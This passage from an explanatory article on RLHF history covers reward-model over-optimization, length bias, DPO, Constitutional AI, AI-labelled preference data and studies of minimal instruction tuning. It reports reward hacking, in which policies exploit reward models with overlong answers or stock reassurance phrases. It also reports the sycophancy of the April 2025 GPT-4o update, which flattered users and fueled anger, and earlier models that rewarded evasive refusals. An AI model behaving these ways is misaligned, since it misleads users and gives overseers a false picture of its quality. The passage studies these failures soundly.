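where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) The first term is the early improvement, and the second grows until it outweighs the first. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 20. By about 148 it is back where it started, and further training makes the model worse than if it had never been optimized.

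Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the result substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one of 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model's mistakes noticeably faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however.

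Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model's parameters stay fixed and the reward model picks the best of $n$ answers. The gold score again rose and then fell, following a slightly different formula. They worked out the formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and used it to correctly predict the results up to 60,000, so its fit is unlikely to be due to chance.

Random errors in the reward model could explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy predicts, but not why it falls. If the proxy were the gold score plus ordinary random noise, picking answers with a higher proxy score would still raise the gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are nearly always better in the training examples, the reward model learns to favor length. The policy then writes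 answers far longer than any of those examples, at lengths where adding more doesn't help. Gao and colleagues had seen models trained like InstructGPT write overly long answers in this way.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty did no more to prevent over-optimization than stopping training early would have, because the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Collecting new comparisons partway through looks more promising. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant, splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. This gives a reason for OpenAI to have repeated the process several times for ChatGPT, but Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction.

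*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found curves similar to those of Gao and colleagues for methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, so replacing PPO does not remove the problem. The same formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding a law for its effect. Another limitation is that the gold model always gives the same verdict and is right by definition, while human labelers disagree with each other and can prefer an answer that isn't good for the person who asked.

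### How much of the gain was length

A reward model's bias toward length is harder to spot than over-optimization that makes the model stop using spaces, because a longer answer may be better. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much PPO relied on this bias. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three preference datasets: open-ended questions judged by people (WebGPT), technical questions ranked by upvotes (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD).

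"A Long Way to Go" separated the effect of length from other changes by sorting answers into length groups 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward improved within each group. If PPO had only made answers longer, the reward would rise overall but not within any group. The paper also trained models without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length, still with a KL penalty.

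| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% is a rough estimate because few WebGPT answers before and after PPO were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share was still only 15%. The last two rows are more troubling because a reward that ignores an answer's content worked about as well as one learned from thousands of human judgments.

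The judges were language models, which may well favor length, but they were not just counting words. On WebGPT, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the supervised model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training also gave longer answers and a lower win rate. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to add content to make its answers longer. Length-only training therefore seems to have improved the content indirectly. The experiment still shows that beating the supervised model is weak evidence that a reward model has learned what people value.

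The preference data had a small bias toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the recorded preferences 56% to 63% of the time, depending on the dataset. The reward models amplified this bias, and their scores for answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models could not confidently predict most of the training comparisons, and that people had tended to choose the longer answer in those the models could.

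Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones had mixed results. On Stack, answers became shorter than the supervised model's and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little except to prefer longer answers.

Better data and larger models seem to reduce the problem. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, the 6.9-billion-parameter PPO model beat the supervised model at every summary length, and in Stiennon and colleagues' earlier work, length explained only about a third of the gain. Huang and colleagues tested only one PPO detail separately, the rescaling of rewards. It lowered the win rate but also made summaries shorter, and at equal lengths the difference mostly disappeared.

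### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar failure in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. An update to GPT-4o, then the product's main model, made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

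OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account the following week and outlined how the company was then training ChatGPT. The company started with a base model and fine-tuned it with supervised learning on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then used reinforcement learning, as it had for InstructGPT, but with several reward signals instead of a single reward model. These signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it. OpenAI said that the weights of the signals shape the model's final behavior, but it did not disclose them or name the learning algorithm.

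The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A post on its developer forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's earlier explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the new signal. It called its account an early assessment and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

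The checks before release did not catch the problem. Automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and went ahead because of their response. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had just become part of the reward. If users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the ratings will favor a sycophantic model in the trial as well as in training.

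Gao and colleagues had explicitly excluded this kind of error from their study, which measured what happens when a reward model predicts the judges' verdicts imperfectly. With GPT-4o, a reward model that perfectly predicted which answers users would like could still have rewarded flattery. A larger reward model or more ratings of the same kind would not have fixed that. OpenAI's remedies were to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when user trials look good.

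## Replacing the reward model and the human labeler, 2022 to 2024

Two parts of ChatGPT's training were especially expensive to copy: running PPO, which needed four models at once, and paying people to compare answers. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed cheaper substitutes for both. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. With AI feedback, a language model, instead of a person, chooses the better answer.

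### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same goal as InstructGPT's PPO stage, without the pretraining term. For a prompt $x$, the policy $\pi$ should write answers $y$ that earn a high reward without drifting far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

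If the reward $r$ is known, the best possible policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

This policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, if two answers were equally likely before, the one whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. The normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

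Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This equation also shows why $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Substituting it into the objective leaves $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise.

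The formula doesn't help much with computing $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ sequences of just ten tokens. But a reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the log-probability ratios into the reward model's loss and train the policy itself:

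$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x, y_w) - h_\theta(x, y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $h_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is an answer's log-ratio. The log-ratio now serves as the reward, which is why the paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

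DPO uses only two models, the one being trained and a frozen reference model, which is half as many as PPO uses. It also doesn't require generating any answers during training.

### One pair of answers

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 0.5 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 0.3. The chosen answer is now about 1.65 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.74 times as likely. The margin between their implied rewards is $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08$. Since $\sigma(0.08)$ is about 0.52, the loss is $-\log 0.52$, or about 0.65. This is only slightly below its value before training, which was $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

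For the model to predict the labeler's choice with 90% confidence, the two log-ratios would have to differ by about 22. If both answers are 100 tokens long, this takes only a modest change per token, such as raising the probability of each token in the chosen answer by about 12% and lowering that of each token in the rejected answer by about 10%.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight for pairs that the model still orders wrongly. In the example, the weight is $\sigma(-0.08)$, or 0.48, and it would fall to 0.1 if the model were 90% confident in the chosen answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

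### Why the chosen answer can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If they were −0.5 and −1.3 instead of +0.5 and −0.3, the loss would still be 0.65, although the chosen answer would now be 39% less likely than before training. This can easily happen because two answers to the same prompt often share much of their wording, so making one less likely can also make the other less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has compared.

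Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* A reference model gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each and never produces answer C. The data contains one comparison, in which A beats B. Any policy that never produces B minimizes the DPO loss, including one that gives A 10% and C 90%. PPO would not arrive at that policy, because the KL penalty for producing C would be infinite.

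Real language models don't give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but the example shows an important difference between DPO and PPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls DPO's KL constraint implicit because it enters only through the reference model. The reference model affects the loss only for answers in the training data, whereas PPO applies the penalty to the answers the policy is currently generating. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

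### The first tests of DPO

Rafailov and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, with an automatic classifier providing the true reward. DPO earned a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence from the starting model, even when PPO could use the classifier directly.

The next test compared DPO and PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. In a separate comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

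The PPO model could probably have been better. Huang and colleagues' later PPO model of similar size did far better against the human-written summaries, although with a different judge and base model. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to outperform a base model, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead. Their results are good evidence that DPO works and is easy to run, but weaker evidence that it is better than well-tuned PPO.

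### Constitutional AI

DPO still needs someone to say which answer is better. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, had already tried giving part of that job to a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. They first had a helpful model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten versions.

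The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt in a large set designed to provoke harmful behavior. A separate feedback model received the conversation, the two answers labeled A and B, and one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One principle was to choose the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probabilities that the feedback model assigned to "A" and "B" as the label. If it gave A 70% and B 30%, the reward model learned to predict a 70% preference for A, which worked much better than treating A as the certain winner. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF.

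An AI model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. The reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the data. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities.

However, the comparison somewhat favored AI feedback. When Anthropic collected the human harmlessness labels, crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". For the new evaluation, it told them to prefer answers that engaged with the question, as long as these were equally harmless, so the human-labeled models had learned an outdated standard. A developer using AI feedback can more easily change the standard, by rewriting a few principles instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels. AI feedback did not prevent over-optimization.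 With too much training, the model added phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts.

### Simulated labelers

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used models in place of human labelers so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply. They built 13 simulated labelers by giving several OpenAI models different prompts. The simulated labelers agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as a fourth person did (66%). Labeling 1,000 pairs of answers for training cost $6 with the simulated labelers and $300 with crowdworkers.

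The researchers added noise to the training labels by reversing 25% of them at random. With human labels, the win rate of models optimized against a reward model rose and then fell, an effect called over-optimization that Gao and colleagues had studied. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt were so consistent that this decline disappeared, which would have misled anyone using them to decide how long to train. The varied, noisy labelers reproduced the decline and ranked eleven systems in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.98).

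Faithful imitation of people's inconsistency was bad for the trained model, however. When people compared PPO models based on LLaMA 7B with text-davinci-003, the win rate depended heavily on who had supplied the training labels:

| Training | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 43% |
| PPO, labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
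| PPO, human labels | 55% |

GPT-4 therefore provided roughly half the improvement that human labels did. Some of this improvement may have come from longer answers, which both the crowdworkers and the simulated labelers preferred. Using the reward model to pick the best of 16 answers raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters.

### UltraFeedback and Zephyr

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label data on a much larger scale. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models answer each one. For each instruction, they picked the models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca to GPT-4, so that the answers would differ in quality and style. They then gave GPT-4 all four answers together, and it scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with reasons. A reward model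 trained only on these scores correctly predicted people's choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average.

Hugging Face combined this data with DPO to make a chatbot called Zephyr. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started with Mistral 7B, a strong base model from the French company Mistral AI. They fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then applied DPO to UltraFeedback with $\beta = 0.1$. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average score as the chosen answer and picked the rejected answer at random from the other three. The experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 processors, and the team collected no human labels.

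On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers in two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with extensive human feedback, scored 6.86, and GPT-3.5 scored 7.94. Because GPT-4 had also labeled Zephyr's training data, the test partly measured how well Zephyr had learned to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 is biased toward models distilled from it. They also noted that Zephyr was much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding, and that they had not addressed safety.

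They also trained shorter versions to see what each stage contributed:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then more on the top-scored answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Without supervised fine-tuning, the model learned the chat template poorly. It sometimes answered a question correctly but then kept printing the template's markers. DPO clearly improved scores on MT-Bench, but the gain on AlpacaEval was within the margin of error.

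The third row resembles a comparison missing from the InstructGPT paper, fine-tuning on only the top-ranked answers. Here, it made the model worse. Rafailov et al. and Dubois et al. likewise found no significant improvement from imitating the preferred answer in each pair. In these experiments, the models benefited from learning which answers to avoid as well as which to imitate.

### Llama 2-Chat's million comparisons

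Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, three months before Zephyr. Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons for the project, according to *Llama 2* (2023). At AlpacaFarm's price for crowdworkers, that many labels would cost about $425,000. Meta's labels probably cost much more, since the annotators wrote the prompts themselves and the conversations averaged almost four turns.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as those the annotators wrote, and moved its budget to comparisons. For each comparison, annotators chose between two answers and rated how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model to score helpfulness and another to score safety, because a single model had trouble with requests where the two conflict.

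The comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and Meta used them to train five successive versions of the chatbot. New batches compared answers from the latest versions, which kept the reward models accurate as the chatbot changed. A fixed dataset like UltraFeedback can't keep a reward model accurate in this way.

For the first four versions, Meta used only rejection sampling. The largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on those. For the fifth version, Meta added PPO after rejection sampling. Rejection sampling also trains a model to imitate preferred answers, but it picks the best of a larger number, which may be why it worked better than imitating the winner of each pair. One side effect was that the third version became worse at writing rhymes, which Meta fixed by adding the best answers from earlier versions to the training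 data.

Even after training on a million comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted annotators' choices only 63.2% of the time. It was right 80.7% of the time when annotators had called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when the difference was negligible. GPT-4, with no training on Meta's data, was not far behind at 58.6% overall.

### What "human feedback" means when a model ranks the answers

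Zephyr's training was not "reinforcement learning from human feedback", because no person compared the answers and DPO involves no reinforcement learning. For this reason, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "learning from preferences" in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

People still influenced the result indirectly. GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback, Cui and colleagues wrote the scoring criteria, and many of UltraFeedback's prompts came from conversations that people had shared. But a GPT-4 label is a prediction of how well an answer meets a written standard, not a record of what a particular person thought of it. Bai and colleagues argued that written standards make training more transparent, since people can read 16 principles but can't take in tens of thousands of labels. The principles do make the stated goals transparent, but they don't reveal the labeling model's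 own biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and an evaluation with the same model as judge is unlikely to reveal them either.

Whether people prefer a model trained on human labels to one trained on AI labels seems to depend on the task. Ahead of AI's *LLM Training* describes a 2023 study in which evaluators preferred a model trained on labels from Google's PaLM 2 about as often as one trained on human labels. In AlpacaFarm, however, human labels had a clear advantage.

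### DPO and PPO on the same data

By 2024 many open models used DPO, and researchers began to compare it more carefully with PPO. Xu and colleagues found that PPO did better in every area they tested. On a set of helpful and harmless dialogues, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

The difference was much larger when the training data didn't resemble the model's own answers. When both methods started from a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on Alpaca's data, the model trained with PPO gave safe answers 99.5% of the time and the one trained with DPO only 55.4%. Fine-tuning on safe answers from the preference data before applying DPO raised DPO's rate to 71.8%. Repeating DPO on newly generated answers labeled by a reward model raised it to 99.9%, but the answers were less helpful than PPO's. This version also requires a reward model and the generation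 of new answers, both of which DPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

On competitive programming problems, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved 15.2%, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none. The DPO model wrote meaningless code, as might be expected if probability had moved to answers outside the training data. PPO's reward in this test came from running the programs on test cases, so the result is weak evidence about learning from human preferences.

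Xu and colleagues also found that a basic version of PPO lowered the success rate on an easier set of programming problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With larger batches and two other changes, the rate was 44.4%. A team that didn't have time to find such settings might well have concluded that DPO was better.

Ivison and colleagues compared the two algorithms on five datasets, using the same 13-billion-parameter supervised model and labeled data for both. The scores are averages over tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The supervised model scored 56.8.

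| Preference data | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors' votes | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| StackExchange | Upvotes | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data changed scores by 6.3 points with either algorithm. PPO's advantage was largest in coding, at 2.9 points, while DPO was 2.5 points better on truthfulness. The two were about equal at instruction following. DPO with good data was therefore a reasonable choice for a team with little money.

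UltraFeedback also beat every human-labeled dataset among the 14 that Ivison and colleagues tested with DPO. This doesn't show that GPT-4 is a better labeler than people, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to labelers. Having separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness seemed to matter more than who gave them. HelpSteer, with 9,270 human-labeled examples scored this way, did about as well as HH-RLHF with 158,530. AlpacaFarm's data allows a closer comparison because it has both human and GPT-4 labels. The model trained on the human labels scored 56.2, and the one trained on GPT-4's labels, which covered twice as many examples, scored 56.9. Neither was meaningfully different from the supervised model they started from.

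## Inducing instruction following with very little training, 2023 to 2025

InstructGPT was trained in three stages on tens of thousands of prompts. Starting in 2023, several groups removed or corrupted parts of this procedure to find out how much of it a base model needs before it answers requests. They cut the number of examples, replaced training with a prompt, scrambled or deleted the instructions, and finally replaced training with a few hand-written rules. Each time, the models followed instructions better than one would expect if they had to learn this from the full procedure.

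### A thousand examples

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote another 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from a successor to Natural Instructions. The requests were varied, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. They were testing what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that later training mainly teaches a model which format to use for abilities it already has.

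Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts and rated its answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. These results include ties, and the other models had different base models, so the figures are weak evidence about training methods. A better comparison is with the same LLaMA model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowdworkers preferred LIMA, even though the Alpaca-tuned model had 52 times as much training data.

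Smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggest why. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange training examples up to 16-fold did not improve the answers, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the same source for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Varied questions from Stack Exchange also worked better than wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions.

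Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found that 44 met the requirements of the prompt. For 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 16 of the answers met them. LIMA had been trained only on single exchanges, and it did worse in conversation, failing in 15 of 42 turns across ten test dialogues. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data reduced this to 1 failure in 46 turns.

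LIMA shows that a model can learn to answer a wide range of requests without a huge set of demonstrations or any reinforcement learning. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model for programming. A small amount of instruction data was enough to make it follow instructions, and further tuning mostly improved its performance on some kinds of task while worsening it on others. But LIMA's thousand examples contain about 750,000 tokens of very carefully chosen text, and the model went through them several times, so they could still have taught it to follow instructions.

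### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how tuning changes a model's choice of each token. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the untuned Llama-2-7B the request and the tuned model's answer so far, then checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. The untuned model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

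The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about dogs, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight appeared at positions where the two models agreed. The two models differed most near the beginning of an answer.

This makes it unlikely that tuning changes most of a model's predictions. It is weaker evidence that tuning has little effect, because the untuned model was always continuing a response that the tuned model had started. After "Thank you for asking! The", almost any continuation will be an answer. A base model that responds to a request for tiramisu with a request for cake goes wrong in the first few tokens, where the differences are concentrated.

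If tuning mainly affects how a response opens and its style, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long and is the same for every request. It describes a helpful and honest assistant, then gives three questions with example answers. The answers typically restate the question in a friendly way, list numbered points and finish with a short summary. In one, the assistant declines to help a user torture a friend who stole money and offers advice instead.

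GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT rated their safety. With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher than their officially tuned versions. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) then tested the same prompt on MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

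| Base model | Lin and colleagues' test: URIAL | Same test: tuned version | MT-Bench: URIAL | MT-Bench: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The first test probably overstated how well URIAL works, because it hardly separates good models from very good ones. GPT-4 scored only 4.80, barely above Llama-2-70B with URIAL. On MT-Bench, the tuned versions of the newer models scored far higher than the base versions with URIAL. Most of the difference for GPT-4 came from the follow-up questions, where its base model scored 5.04 with URIAL and the tuned model 9.03. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges. Extending them to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-up questions from 5.31 to 6.44,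 still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Some of URIAL's success also came from the way the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, an untuned Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures the untuned model did much worse, while the tuned version did about equally well at every setting. This suggests that tuning helps a model answer reliably when the software samples less probable tokens.

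URIAL shows that a model can give competent single answers without any change to its parameters. It still needs examples, though, and the three it uses demonstrate the behavior in question, a request followed by an answer.

### Stripped and scrambled instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) kept the training but altered the instructions. They trained the 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5 on 756 tasks from the second version of Natural Instructions and tested it on 119 others. In one experiment, they removed the meaning from every task definition, leaving only the list of permitted labels for classification tasks and nothing for most other tasks. In another, they kept the definitions but replaced the worked example with one that had the right format and a wrong answer.

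Models trained on the stripped definitions scored almost the same as models trained on the originals. The wrong examples also made almost no difference with at most 50 training items per task, and only a slight difference with 200.

Kung and Peng suspected that the models were mainly learning what an answer should look like. Before tuning, T5 gave one of the permitted labels 27% of the time and got 13% of classification items right. After training on a single item per task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time and got 43% right, about what random choice among the permitted labels would score (42.6%). With 200 items per task, accuracy rose to 52%, so the model had learned something beyond the format.

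Older results should also be read against the random baseline. T0, which was trained on many existing tasks, got only 34% of these classification items right, which is worse than guessing. It got 51% when the researchers restricted it to the permitted labels, so its low score had come largely from answers in the wrong form.

These experiments show that a large gain on unseen tasks is not in itself evidence that a model uses its instructions. They are weaker evidence that instructions don't matter, because each one left the model another source of information about the task. A model with a stripped definition still had two worked examples to infer the task from, and a model with a wrong example still had the definition. Alpaca, which had been trained on a wide range of requests, did depend on definitions. When Kung and Peng tested it without further training, stripping the definitions lowered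 its score on open-ended tasks from 44.4 to 34.8.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, applied the same idea to much larger models. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words in the instructions of about 123,000 training examples, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. This rarely reduced performance and sometimes improved it. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.6% after training with every instruction damaged and 78.1% after training with clean instructions.

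In a smaller experiment, they shuffled all the words in every instruction. After tuning on these, the 8-billion-parameter Llama solved 58% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% after normal tuning, a difference within the margin of error. The untuned model also solved 56%, and on a set of hard reasoning tasks it scored 65.8%, higher than either tuned version. The prompts included worked examples, so even a base model could do the tasks by following them. The study therefore shows that tuning can preserve such scores without clean instructions, but it hardly tests whether a model will answer a request that comes without examples.

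### Training on answers alone

Hewitt and colleagues trained models on responses without the instructions. They reasoned that instruction tuning could teach a model both that it should answer requests and what a desirable answer looks like. Their method, response tuning, keeps the ordinary supervised objective but replaces each instruction with an empty string, so it can directly teach only the second.

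The training data was LIMA's, including the 30 dialogues. At test time, the model received a normal request in the chat template and had to answer it, though nothing in its tuning had connected requests with answers.

On AlpacaEval, Llama-2-7B tuned only on responses won 43.3% of comparisons against the same model tuned on those responses paired with their instructions, while the untuned model won 2.4%. Response tuning also raised the win rate of OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers had not intentionally put instruction data in its pretraining, from 4.7% to 43.7%.

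The researchers tested two ways that information about requests might have leaked in. The first was through the wording of the template's markers, but when they replaced that wording with the letters A and B, Llama's win rate was still 41.8%. The second was through answers that begin by restating the question. The researchers had GPT-4 identify these answers, 99 of the 1,030, and rewrite them without the restatement. OLMo's win rate barely changed, from 43.7% to 43.3%.

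An, Kim and Kim independently reached a similar result in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), using four newer base models and human raters. The raters found 94% of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's answers unacceptable. Training on Alpaca-style answers alone reduced this to 2%, and training on instructions and answers together reduced it to 1%. With LIMA's smaller dataset, the figures were 13% and 7%. Training on refusals alone could also teach the models to refuse unsafe requests, as long as the refusals explained which safety rule applied, but it took more examples than training on requests and refusals together.

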